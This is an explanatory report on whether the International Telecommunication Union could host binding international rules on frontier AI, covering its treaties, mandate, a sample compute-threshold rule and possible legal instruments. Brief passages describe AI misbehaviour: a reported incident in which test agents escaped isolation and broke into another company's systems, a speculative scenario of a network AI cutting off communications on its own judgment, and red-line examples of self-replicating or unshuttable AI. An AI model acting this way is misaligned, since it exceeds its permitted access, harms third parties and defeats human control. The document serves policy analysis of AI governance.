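# The International Telecommunication Union as a Host for Binding AI Rules

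## The ITU and what a binding AI rule would be

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations specialized agency for telecommunications. It is based in Geneva and has 194 member states, almost every state in the world. Governments use it to share out the radio spectrum and satellite orbits, agree on technical standards for networks, and help developing countries build them. In the past decade the ITU has also worked on artificial intelligence, mainly through its AI for Good summits and technical standards.

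Governments that want common rules for the most capable AI models would need a place to negotiate those rules and an organisation to administer them. Such models, usually called frontier AI models, are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The ITU is one possible host because it already administers treaties that bind nearly all states on a technology that keeps changing. Whether it could do the same for frontier AI depends on what kind of organisation it is and what a binding rule would require it to do.

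### How the ITU works

Twenty European states founded the organisation in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union. Until then a telegram often had to stop at a border, where a clerk wrote it out and handed it to the neighbouring country's operators. In 1932 governments merged the telegraph treaty with a separate radio treaty and adopted the present name.

The ITU works mainly through three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector manages the use of frequencies and orbits so that one country's transmitters do not disrupt another's. It also keeps the Master International Frequency Register, which records the frequencies states have assigned to their stations. In the Telecommunication Standardization Sector, study groups of officials and company engineers write technical standards called Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty makes them binding. The Telecommunication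 Development Sector gives technical assistance to poorer countries.

The Plenipotentiary Conference sits above the sectors and brings together all Member States every four years. It sets general policy and the budget, elects the ITU's leaders and can amend the founding treaties. Two-thirds of the Member States can also call an extraordinary session with a restricted agenda. The 2026 conference opened in Doha on 9 November for three weeks, and the organisers expected around 3,000 participants, according to an ITU announcement carried by Business News This Week (2026).

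A Council of 48 elected states governs the ITU between conferences. Africa has 13 of the seats, Asia and Australasia 13, the Americas nine, Western Europe eight, and Eastern Europe and northern Asia five. The United States and China were both elected for 2027 to 2030, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). A General Secretariat handles daily business under Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American whom the Doha conference re-elected with 164 of 173 votes. Her stated priorities for the second term centre on the 2 billion people who are still offline, and include AI as a source of opportunity, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026).

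Each Member State has one vote. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies also belong to the ITU, and those that are Sector Members can take part in adopting Recommendations. None of these bodies can vote at the conferences that make treaties. An AI developer could therefore help write an ITU standard on model testing, but only states could make it a treaty obligation.

The ITU rests on two founding treaties, the Constitution and the Convention. Governments signed them in 1992 and they entered into force in July 1994, according to the International Trade Centre's *Constitution and Convention of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)*. Two further treaties, called the Administrative Regulations, govern the use of telecommunications. The Radio Regulations date back to 1906, according to the ITU's *Administrative Regulations Collection*, and World Radiocommunication Conferences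 revise them every three to four years. The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) contain general principles for international services. Article 4 of the ITU Constitution makes both sets of regulations "binding on all Member States", and it ranks the Constitution above the Convention and the Convention above the Regulations. Under Article 6, a state must also impose the rules on operators that it authorises to run international services, or to run stations that could cause harmful interference abroad. Operators are then accountable to their government under national law, and the government is accountable to other states.

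### Binding, enforceable and hosted

A rule is *binding* when it places a duty on states in international law. It is *enforceable* when a breach has consequences, and it has a *host* when an organisation negotiates, administers or polices it. These properties are separate, but people often call a rule "binding" when they mean that it is enforceable or that an international organisation supports it.

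The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 bound its parties to renounce war as an instrument of national policy, but it created no organisation to monitor compliance and set no penalty for violations. Japan, one of the parties, invaded Manchuria three years later. Treaties of this kind can still work where each state complies because the others do. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists them as an option for AI but does not cover them in its survey of organisations.

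American export controls on advanced AI chips are enforceable, because a foreign company that diverts chips in breach of its licence can lose access to more of them. The controls lack the other two properties, because the company's home state has no duty under international law to uphold them and no international organisation runs them.

The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards, has a host and lacks the rest. A commission under two UN agencies maintains it, and countries all over the world recognise it, but a state that ignores a Codex standard breaks no duty by doing so. (World Trade Organization rules do refer to the Codex. Any legal duty in that case comes from the trade agreement.)

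Rules can also have two of the properties. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, has no treaty behind its recommendations, but it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then become wary of doing business there. The Radio Regulations, by contrast, bind states and have a host. A report of the Parliament of Australia on their 2023 revision treats their technical and operating limits as mandatory. It is harder to say what happens to a state that breaks them, and a government that wanted to copy them for AI would have to answer that question.

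### Who has proposed the ITU

Few authors have proposed the ITU itself as the host for binding AI rules. *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and mentions the ITU only in passing, once among existing organisations that states could adapt to AI and once as an example of a body that sets soft norms. This is partly because the review's subject is new institutions, but the wider literature is much the same. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional treaty on AI safety, cites proposals for a framework convention and for a multinational consortium to build advanced AI. When the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) looked for an organisation to publish regular reports on the risks of advanced AI, a much lighter task than regulation, it named the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International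 Science Council as candidates.

Most authors who want strong powers start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes national rules that apply above a set amount of computing power, with an international agency to harmonise and monitor them. States would join to get access to advanced AI chips. The ITU has its own inducement in radio, where states want other countries to respect their frequencies, but it controls nothing a developer needs to train a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, instead divides the problem by function. It sketches four types of institution, one of which would set safety standards, help states to apply them and monitor compliance. The paper does not name the ITU for any of these roles,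 but it leaves open whether an existing organisation or a new one should fill each.

The closest thing to an endorsement is a 2024 opinion piece in CircleID, *The UN’s AI Leadership*, by Gregory Francis of the consultancy Access Partnership. Francis wrote that the ITU had just taken on a mandate to coordinate AI safety worldwide, and he thought the role as apt for the UN as nuclear, maritime or air safety. He inferred the mandate from the fact that industry leaders and UN agencies were present and did not object. No treaty conference had voted on it. He did not want the ITU to regulate, and he described its ability to convene treaty-making conferences as a risk that companies should manage. In a comment below the piece, Anthony Rutkowski disputed the premise, saying that only a handful of countries take part in the ITU's work and that the important technical work happens elsewhere.

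Two other proposals borrow from telecommunications but choose a body other than the ITU. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on Intelsat, which began as an international consortium for communications satellites. Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), argues for a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. Huang would copy the ITU's expert study groups, but he rejects expert bodies like the ITU as a complete model because they "can recommend but cannot compel". He is right about Recommendations and the AI for Good programme, but he overlooks the Administrative Regulations, which are treaties and the main reason to consider the ITU.

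The UN's own bodies have been cautious too. Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2023 that he would look favourably on a new AI agency and suggested the IAEA as the model, but a year later his advisory body did not recommend one, as ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reported. Amandeep Singh Gill, a member of the body, said that an agency was not needed for now. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) came from a working group that the ITU led jointly with UNESCO and that therefore had reason to put the ITU forward, but it favoured a network of existing agencies, each working within its own mandate. An earlier United Nations University paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), advised against a technical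 regulator on the ground that the UN has little capacity for technical oversight of these models and would do better at building norms and consensus.

The ITU's leaders are not seeking to host binding AI rules either. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, then the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said at the AI for Good summit in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, the ITU started that week with an expert focus group "rather than a rulebook" (The Next Web, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, 2026).

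There is still a reasonable case for the ITU. Its membership is close to universal, so a rule made there could reach states that a group of rich countries would leave out. Its treaties and the conferences that revise them already exist. This matters because the UN white paper warns that new international law takes shape slowly while AI moves fast, and *International AI Institutions* finds that states increasingly prefer extending old bodies to creating new ones. The ITU also keeps a working register of technical systems that states operate or license, and it writes standards with companies' participation, which a testing rule would need. A new agency would have to build all of this first, though none of it shows that states would accept an AI rule from the ITU.

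### A sample rule and its threshold

It is hard to judge a host without a rule for it to carry. The sample rule below is an illustration. No state has proposed it, and treaty text would need much more detail. Under it, each state must:

1. notify an international register before a developer under its jurisdiction trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations;
2. have the model tested and share the results; and
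3. stop the training or the release if the model fails a listed test.

Suppose a company in a participating state plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Its government would file a notice before the run begins. Testers would then check the model for dangerous abilities on a list that states had agreed on beforehand, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into protected networks without help. The government would share the results with other states. If the model failed, the government would have to order the company to stop, however much the company had already spent.

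The rule is addressed to states, as the ITU's treaties are, and reaches companies through national law. Its three parts would place very different burdens on a host. Receiving notices requires a form, a database and a few staff. Testing requires specialists with access to the model, although they could work for a national institute rather than the host. The duty to stop places the greatest burden on states, so it is the part that most needs consequences for a breach.

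A computing operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold is far beyond the reach of a university or an ordinary company because it is meant to identify a small number of very large projects before anyone knows what the finished models can do.

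Lawmakers have already used similar compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the sample threshold, and its developer must notify the European Commission. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies from 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26 as its general threshold for reporting planned training runs to the US government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first part of the sample rule would therefore add little beyond sending the notice to an international register. The third part goes further, because none of these three measures obliges a developer to stop training automatically when a model fails a set test.

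The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. GPT-4's total is a fifth of the sample rule's threshold and Grok 4's is five times the threshold, so the rule would have covered only Grok 4. Leading developers seldom publish their totals, so outsiders can only estimate whether newer models exceed the threshold.

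Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than the older GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold could also cover many models that are no longer near the frontier as chips get cheaper, and states would have to raise it.

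## Whether the ITU's mandate reaches frontier AI

States can make treaties on almost any subject, but an international organisation has only the powers that its members gave it, expressly or by implication, in its founding treaty. A government that wanted the ITU to administer the sample rule would have to show that the ITU's founding treaties already cover the training and testing of AI models, or persuade the other members to amend them.

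### The nuclear weapons opinion

The leading case on these limits concerns another UN agency, the World Health Organization (WHO). In May 1993 its assembly voted to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. A specialized agency may put a legal question to the Court only if the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court accepted that the question was legal but found that it fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities, and so declined to answer by eleven votes to three. On the same day it answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has much wider powers.

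The judges read the WHO's constitution as they would any treaty, looking at the ordinary meaning of its words, its purpose and the members' later practice. They held that the WHO could deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health and take measures to protect people if a state used them. The legality of that use did not affect this work, because the injuries would be the same either way. The question of legality therefore lacked a "sufficient connection" with the WHO's functions. The assembly had also reasoned that prevention is the only remedy, because nobody can treat the victims of a nuclear war adequately. The Court replied that the WHO could prevent harm only by means within its own functions.

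The International Court of Justice based this on a general rule it called the principle of speciality. States create an organisation to promote particular common interests, and those interests limit its powers. It can also have implied powers, but only those essential to its duties. The Court added that a specialized agency must not encroach on other parts of the UN system. Disarmament and the use of force belong to the UN itself, and an agency cannot take them up merely because weapons might affect its objectives.

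Past practice did not bring the request within the WHO's powers, because earlier WHO resolutions on nuclear war had dealt with its effects on health. The assembly's vote did not do so either. The Court said that a majority may follow every rule of procedure and still adopt something that exceeds the organisation's powers.

The opinion dealt with a request for legal advice rather than a new treaty obligation, so it does not settle what an ITU conference may adopt. Its reasoning still applies because the ITU is also a specialized agency with a constitution that lists its purposes. On that reasoning, a rule on frontier AI would have to serve a purpose that the ITU already has, and it would not be enough that frontier AI could affect telecommunications.

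### What counts as telecommunication

The ITU's purposes under Article 1 of its Constitution include cooperation among states for the "rational use of telecommunications of all kinds", technical assistance to developing countries, and a "broader approach" to telecommunication issues in the global information economy. To pursue them, the ITU may make regulations and publish information on "telecommunication matters". Even the clause that lets the Plenipotentiary Conference take up other business refers to other "telecommunication questions".

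The ITU Constitution ties the organization's task of promoting measures for the safety of life to the cooperation of telecommunication services, as when a radio station gives priority to a distress call. A supporter of the sample rule might cite this task, but stopping a model from helping someone build a weapon is a different kind of safety measure.

Whether the ITU's mandate reaches frontier AI therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "telecommunication". An annex to the ITU Constitution defines it as the transmission, emission or reception of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. ("Intelligence" here means information or news, not AI.) The definition covers almost any content and medium, but only the acts of sending and receiving. It does not mention storing information or computing with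 it.

The Administrative Regulations are narrower still, since under Article 4 they regulate "the use of telecommunications". The International Telecommunication Regulations concern international services, which the annex defines as offers of a telecommunication capability between offices or stations in different countries. The companies that Article 6 covers are "operating agencies", such as telephone companies, which run installations for international services or installations that could interfere with them. An AI developer does not become an operating agency by training a model, or by buying an Internet connection as any other business does.

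The Constitution reaches beyond telecommunications at one point. In Article 45, states recognise the need to take all practicable steps to stop electrical equipment of every kind from causing harmful interference to radio. The article covers even a factory motor, which is not a telecommunication device, if it interferes with radio signals in this way. This is the best precedent in the text for regulating an outside technology because of its effects, but the drafters provided for it expressly and had only harm to radio services in mind.

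### From telecommunications to ICTs

The ITU's work has spread beyond telephones and radio. According to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the organisation has taken on information and communication technologies (ICTs) and more studies of the Internet since its 1998 Plenipotentiary Conference. Its resolutions now deal with subjects such as cybersecurity, the protection of children online and Internet addresses. If the members had agreed through this practice that the Constitution covers ICTs in general, computers would be within the mandate and AI might be too.

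The members' decisions on the wording suggest that they have not agreed to this. In 2006 the states of the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional organisation, held that "telecommunication" was still the best description of the ITU's mandate, according to APT's *Definition of ICT*. A working group later offered the members a choice between defining ICT in the founding treaties and staying flexible. The 2010 Plenipotentiary Conference kept the existing definition of telecommunication, which APT counted as a success for its own proposal.

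The conference asked for a working definition of ICT. A group of members considered 28 proposals and defined ICT as technologies and equipment that handle information and communication, for instance by creating, storing or transmitting it. That wording alone would cover an AI data centre. But the ITU's *Report on the work carried out by the Correspondence Group* (2014) attached the conditions that the definition not include content, services, software or applications, not appear in the Constitution or Convention, and not expand the scope of the ITU's activities. Canada wanted it kept out of the Administrative Regulations as well. Brazil, the United States and four European states warned against reading their participation as willingness to widen the ITU's work. A frontier model is software, so it would fall outside even this broader term.

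Some governments wanted wider treaty language. In an ITU compilation of proposals for the 2012 conference on the ITRs, the Arab states proposed applying the regulations to "telecommunication/ICT" services, while the United States proposed keeping "telecommunication". A draft on the mailing list of KICTANet (2012), a Kenyan ICT policy network, had a separate definition of "Telecommunication/ICT" in square brackets, which in treaty drafts usually mark text that states have not agreed on.

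The states that resist a wider mandate worry mainly about the Internet. Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments share the work of setting its standards and running its naming system, whereas only governments vote at ITU treaty conferences. The Internet Society, a non-profit and ITU Sector Member, argues that a wider mandate could centralise control over routing and addressing in the ITU and split the network into incompatible parts. It wanted the ITU to keep any AI studies within its technical remit. A government that proposed adding AI to the mandate would probably meet the same objection, even if it did not want to govern the Internet, because most people use AI over the Internet and the two are hard to separate in a treaty text.

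At the 2026 conference in Doha, the 179 participating states reached consensus on promoting secure and interoperable uses of AI, supporting international standards and best practices, and helping developing countries build skills, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). Consensus is better evidence than a divided vote of how members understand their treaty, and here it supports a role for the ITU in AI standards. But none of these priorities concerns what a developer may train. The WHO was in a similar position in 1996, when its years of work on the medical effects of nuclear war gave it no power over the legality of the weapons.

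### AI that runs a telephone network

The ITU's mandate most clearly reaches AI when a telephone company lets an AI model route its international calls. The model divides traffic among cables and shuts down failing links. The mandate applies because the company is an operating agency, the model helps to provide an international service, and a mistake could cut off callers in another country. The ITU also set up an expert group on machine learning in networks in 2018 and has since adopted several Recommendations on the subject, beginning with a general architecture in 2019.

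That history comes from *Use of AI in International Telecommunication Services* (Hill, 2023). Hill, a Sector Member, submitted it to the ITU's expert group on the ITRs, which was reviewing whether the treaty needed revision and did not reach consensus. The submission described AI embedded in a company's operating system, running on the computers that support international networks. Such an AI might decide to cut off communications because they contribute to global warming, or because disinformation causes unrest. The scenario is speculative, but it concerns a failure of telecommunications, so it falls within the ITU's subject.

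Hill (2024), in *Overall considerations and detailed analysis*, was open about the limits of the argument. The paper conceded that many aspects of AI are outside the ITU's scope and claimed only that AI in international telecommunication services is "squarely within" it. Hill proposed three AI clauses for Article 3 of the ITRs, and later placed them in Article 3.3 of the 2012 version. Under them, Member States would:

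- endeavour to ensure that AI systems are transparent, so that people can tell when something is AI-produced and developers disclose training data and model architectures;
- ensure that the builders of AI systems are accountable for the outputs; and
- ensure that AI systems do not have full autonomous control of critical systems or infrastructure.

The transparency clause is the weakest of these because a state could comply by trying, even if it failed, while the clauses on accountability and control would require states to achieve a result.

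In September 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. Hill (2024) argued in *AI Treaty* that the clauses on transparency and accountability were consistent with the Council's treaty, but made no such claim for the clause on autonomous control. The Council's treaty shows that some states will accept treaty duties on AI. It is weak evidence that they want those duties in the ITRs, since they chose to negotiate in an organisation whose work is human rights.

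A year later, in *Call for AI Red Lines*, Hill (2025) discussed a more ambitious text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In it, more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, call for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Their examples include bans on AI systems that pose as humans, that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people cannot shut down after losing control of them. Hill described the draft clauses as consistent with these examples.

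Hill's clauses may be consistent with the appeal, but they cover much less. All three apply only to AI, or to infrastructure, "used for the international telecommunication network". Within that scope, the transparency clause overlaps with the appeal's ban on posing as a human, and the limit on autonomous control has something in common with its demand that people be able to shut a system down. The appeal would also ban the development of certain systems regardless of location or purpose, while Hill's clauses do not restrict development unless the system is for the network.

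The clauses would cover a small program that balances traffic between two undersea cables, and its developer would be expected to disclose the training data. They would not cover a model trained with five times the computing power in the sample rule until someone used it for the network. They also do not require notice before training or tests for dangerous abilities, and they impose no duty to stop. This narrow wording keeps the clauses within the ITU's mandate. Without it, they would be a general law on AI, which Hill's concession about the ITU's scope would not support.

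### AI agents that break into systems abroad

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States. If the victim had been a French hospital, the French government might well have looked for an international organisation that could hold the United States to a rule.

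The ITU would have some claim to be that organisation. Every command the agents sent would have crossed a border as a signal on a telecommunication network. ITU conferences have passed resolutions on security in the use of ICTs, and the 2012 ITRs contain a security provision, as Hill points out. Article 45 gives the claim some support by analogy, because it allows for rules on equipment outside the telecommunication sector when that equipment disrupts radio.

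However, the networks in such an attack work as their operators intend, and the harm comes from entering someone else's computers. Fraudsters also use telephones to steal people's savings, but states deal with this through criminal law and banking rules. The UN also has a separate Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity, and the Internet Society wants the ITU to limit itself to technical assistance so that it does not conflict with such processes. The Court's warning about encroaching on other parts of the UN system would strengthen that objection.

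The ITU's authority over frontier AI is therefore contested, and would depend largely on the rule. The ITU would have a good claim to require network operators to help trace and block an attack by AI agents, particularly one aimed at the telecommunication network. Its claim to require developers to test agents for hacking skills before release would be much weaker, since that rule would apply before the agents had sent any signal abroad.

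### Training inside one data centre

The sample rule begins with a training run, which may take place in a single building. Even this could count as telecommunication under a literal reading of the definition, because the tens of thousands of chips in a large cluster exchange signals over electrical and optical links throughout the run.

That reading would also cover the signals between a desktop computer and its printer. The Court reads a treaty's words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and the ITU Constitution is about cooperation between states on the means by which people and stations communicate. Its preamble recognises each state's sovereign right to regulate its own telecommunication, and its definition of an international service requires offices or stations in different countries. Traffic that stays inside one building does not serve the treaty's purpose or meet that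 definition.

If a developer split one training run between data centres in two countries, the link between them would be international telecommunication, and the ITU could regulate it. That authority would not extend to the number of computing operations at either data centre or to the abilities of the finished model.

Supporters could instead argue that, because a sufficiently capable model might one day disable telephone networks across a continent, the ITU should be able to stop its training before it gains that ability. This argument closely resembles the WHO's argument about nuclear war and would probably fail for the same reason. A danger to telecommunications gives the ITU grounds to use its existing functions to protect networks and help restore them, but not authority over every activity that could cause the danger. Under the present text, training inside one data centre is outside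 the mandate.

### The three parts of the sample rule

The duty to notify a register before training falls outside the mandate. Article 1 provides for the registration of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and the ITU's general power to collect information covers only telecommunication matters. The ITU could ask states to register AI models that run international networks, but those notices would arrive when an operator put a model to use, long after the training that the sample rule is meant to cover. States could also send notices about training voluntarily, and the secretariat might file them if no member objected.

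Whether a model test is connected with telecommunications depends on what it looks for. A test of whether a model can break into protected networks has an arguable connection. A test of whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon has none, and would fit better with bodies that deal with health or disarmament. The ITU could promote security testing indirectly by proposing that operators of international networks use only models that have passed certain tests. This would put some pressure on developers who want telephone companies as customers, though a developer could avoid the tests by giving up those customers.

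The duty to stop is furthest from the ITU's mandate when it applies to training. The ITU could plausibly require an operator to disconnect a failed model from an international network. But an order to abandon a training run, or to withhold a model from hospitals, banks and the public, would regulate AI itself rather than telecommunications.

If a conference adopted the whole rule anyway, no court would automatically strike it down. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1996 that each organ initially decides on its own powers, and it reviewed the WHO's decision only because the WHO had asked for its opinion. States that favoured the rule might well apply it among themselves. But opponents would have a ready legal reason to disregard it, because the Constitution prevails over the Regulations. To remove that reason, supporters would have to amend the Constitution or put the rule in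 a separate treaty with its own purposes.

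## Choosing the legal instrument

A government that wanted the ITU to administer the sample rule would have four legal options. It could propose amending the ITU's Constitution or Convention, revising the Radio Regulations, or revising the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). It could also negotiate a separate AI treaty that named the ITU as its secretariat or as the supervisor of its register. The options differ in how soon states could adopt them, whom they would bind and how much of the rule they could contain.

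### How the ITU's treaties bind states and companies

Article 54 of the ITU Constitution confirms the ranking in Article 4. It makes the Administrative Regulations "binding international instruments" but subjects them to the Constitution and the Convention. A duty to stop training runs is outside the ITU's mandate, so it would be open to challenge if it were put in the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), which are part of the Administrative Regulations. Putting it in the Convention instead would not help, because the Constitution prevails over the Convention too.

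Article 4 also lists the two sets of Administrative Regulations by name. Before an ITU conference could adopt a third set on AI with the same force, Member States would have to add it to the list and decide which conference could revise it.

Article 4 describes the Regulations as "binding on all Member States", but Article 54 limits how far this applies to revisions. A state that joins the ITU accepts the Regulations adopted before the Constitution was signed in 1992, apart from any reservations it keeps. A later revision binds only the states that consent to it, although silence can sometimes count as consent. Any AI clause would be a later revision, so it would not bind all 194 ITU members on the day a conference adopted it.

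Article 6 extends these duties to the operators that a state authorises. Governments impose them mostly through licences, which a telephone company can lose if it ignores the rules.

### Whether an AI developer is an operating agency

Training a model does not make a developer an operating agency, but some developers also own networks. Google, which trains the Gemini models, owns undersea cables, including one between the United States and France, and is arguably an operating agency with respect to that cable. Read literally, Article 6 would then require the United States to impose every provision of the ITU's treaties on Google, including any rule on training. A rival that rented its connections would not be subject to that rule, and Google could avoid it by moving its cables into a separate company. It makes more sense to read Article 6 as covering only a company's telecommunication business.

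Drafters could avoid the problem by addressing the duty to states, as the sample rule does. Hill's draft clauses for the ITRs take this approach, since they do not treat the builders of AI systems as operating agencies. Members of the ITU's expert group on the ITRs disagreed about whether the treaty should mention companies. According to the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), some thought it should deal only with states because Article 6 already covers operators, while others thought a revised text might properly refer to private parties.

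If the duty fell on states, each would need a domestic law giving it power over training runs. The European Union and California already have laws on frontier developers that they could extend. A state whose only relevant law is its telecommunications act would have to write a new one.

### What each conference could adopt, and when

Only the Plenipotentiary Conference can amend the Constitution and the Convention, and its next ordinary session after Doha falls in 2030. A proposed amendment must reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before the conference opens. The deadline for Doha was 9 March 2026, according to ITU's *Documents* page for the conference. A government starting work on an amendment now therefore has until early 2030 to draft it and find support, unless two-thirds of the members call an extraordinary session.

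The Plenipotentiary could write the whole sample rule into the Constitution, the ITU's highest-ranking treaty, but every change to the compute threshold would then require another constitutional amendment. Supporters would do better to amend the purposes in Article 1 and add a set of AI regulations to the list in Article 4, leaving the threshold and the tests to those regulations. A second conference would then have to write the regulations, which would delay a working rule until well into the 2030s.

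World Radiocommunication Conferences revise the Radio Regulations. China is due to host the next one in Shanghai at the end of 2027, with an agenda that includes space and lunar communications (ITU, 2026). A conference may consider only questions within its competence and related to its agenda. An AI proposal would probably have to wait for the following conference, in 2030 or 2031, and would still have to concern radio. States could agree, for example, to notify the ITU before an AI system takes control of a satellite network's frequencies, but they could not use the Radio Regulations to control the training of a general-purpose model.

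The ITRs cover a wider subject and might be open to revision sooner. Only a World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) can revise them, and it has no regular schedule. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications, a group of Russia and other mostly post-Soviet states, proposed holding one in 2028, hosted by the same country as that year's standardization assembly. The expert group did not agree on this, and its members' suggestions ranged from suspending all discussion of the ITRs to holding a conference that might abolish them. A WCIT could adopt the narrow version of the sample rule that fits the ITU's mandate, with notices, security tests and disconnection for AI models that run international networks.

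Interested states could call a diplomatic conference to adopt a separate treaty whenever they were ready, without needing an ITU conference. The Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate its AI treaty, which suggests that 2029 is a plausible early date for a new one, although talks that included China and Russia as well as the United States could easily take longer. The ITU would also have to accept its role. Its Council can make provisional agreements with other international organisations, but it would probably leave a decision this contentious to the 2030 Plenipotentiary.

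The dates below are the earliest realistic dates for adoption, not entry into force, given the calendar. They are not forecasts.

| Instrument | Adopting conference | Earliest realistic date | Whom it binds | What it could hold of the sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the Constitution or Convention | Plenipotentiary Conference | 2030 | Member States that ratify it | All three parts, if it amends the Constitution; a Convention amendment alone could not reach training |
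| Revision of the Radio Regulations | World Radiocommunication Conference | 2030 or 2031 | Member States that consent, and radio operators through them | No part as written; at most, notices and tests for AI that runs radio stations |
| Revision of the ITRs | WCIT | 2028, if states agree to hold one | Member States that consent, and operators of international services through them | Notices, security tests and disconnection for AI in international networks; nothing on training |
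| Separate AI treaty | Diplomatic conference called by interested states | About 2029; the ITU's acceptance in 2030 | States that ratify it, whether or not they belong to the ITU | All three parts |

A revision of the ITRs could come first, but it would not cover training runs, the main subject of the sample rule. A government that wants to cover training has to choose between amending the Constitution and negotiating a separate treaty. The separate treaty looks easier, because states that dislike it can stay out and do not have to be outvoted. But it gives up part of the reason for choosing the ITU, because a new treaty starts with no parties and states would have to be recruited one at a time.

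A group of members could also use Article 42 of the Constitution, which lets states make special arrangements on telecommunication matters that do not concern the whole membership. The Secretary-General may act as depositary, keeping the signed text and recording who has joined. Ten governments could use such an arrangement to set common rules for AI in the networks that connect them. The arrangement would not cover AI training, because Article 42 is also limited to telecommunication matters.

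### Updating the tests without a new treaty

Some members of the expert group objected that a treaty is too inflexible to regulate a new technology in a competitive market. The objection applies strongly to the second part of the sample rule. Developers and researchers keep finding better ways to test models, so a method that states write into a treaty in 2030 might be useless by 2033.

The Radio Regulations offer a partial solution called incorporation by reference. Many of the treaty's technical details are in Recommendations, which are normally voluntary. If a provision of the Regulations requires states or stations to follow a particular Recommendation, and a World Radiocommunication Conference has approved the reference, that text becomes as binding as the treaty. One such Recommendation sets out the nine-digit numbers that identify ships by radio. The 2023 conference again incorporated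 texts by reference (European Space Policy Institute [ESPI], 2024), and the revised Regulations took effect on 1 January 2025.

The reference is to one dated version of the text, so if the study group later revises the Recommendation, the old version stays binding until another conference updates the reference. This protects states from being bound by rules they never approved, but the binding text changes only every three or four years.

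For AI, a treaty article could require each state to ensure that models above the threshold are tested using the method in a named Recommendation. The Recommendation would set details such as how many attempts the model gets at each task, which software tools it may use and how testers should try to bypass its safeguards. Specialists could revise the method between conferences, with help from developers that were Sector Members. At the next conference, states would vote only on the treaty's reference to the Recommendation, without reopening the duty to test.

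Three or four years is still a long time in AI. Drafters could shorten the delay by referring to whichever version of the Recommendation is current. A new method would then bind states as soon as the study group adopted it, so a state could be bound by a duty that companies had helped to write and its own diplomats had never accepted. That might be tolerable for the details of how to run a test, but it would be much harder to accept for the pass mark, because under the third part of the rule a model that fails must not be trained further or released. A sensible division would let specialists update the procedure while states kept control of the list of dangerous abilities and the pass mark.

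The International Telecommunication Regulations mention the ITU's standardization Recommendations, but Article 1 provides that a mention does not give a Recommendation the same legal status as the treaty. To make AI tests in Recommendations binding, a World Conference on International Telecommunications would have to change that article or write an exception to it. A separate treaty could include whatever procedure its parties chose for updating the tests.

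### The Space Protocol

The ITU has already considered supervising a register that another organisation's treaty created. In 2001 governments adopted the Cape Town Convention, which protects lenders who finance expensive equipment that moves between countries. A bank that finances an aircraft, for example, wants to be sure it can recover the aircraft from any country if the airline stops paying. The bank records its claim in an international registry, and earlier claims take priority over later ones. Separate protocols apply the system to different kinds of equipment. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works to harmonise private law, oversees the project.

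A conference in Berlin adopted a protocol for satellites and other space assets in March 2012. Satellites posed a particular difficulty for lenders because courts normally apply the law of the place where equipment is located, and no such law exists for equipment in orbit, as ITU's *Supervisory Authority of the future international registration system for Space Assets* explains.

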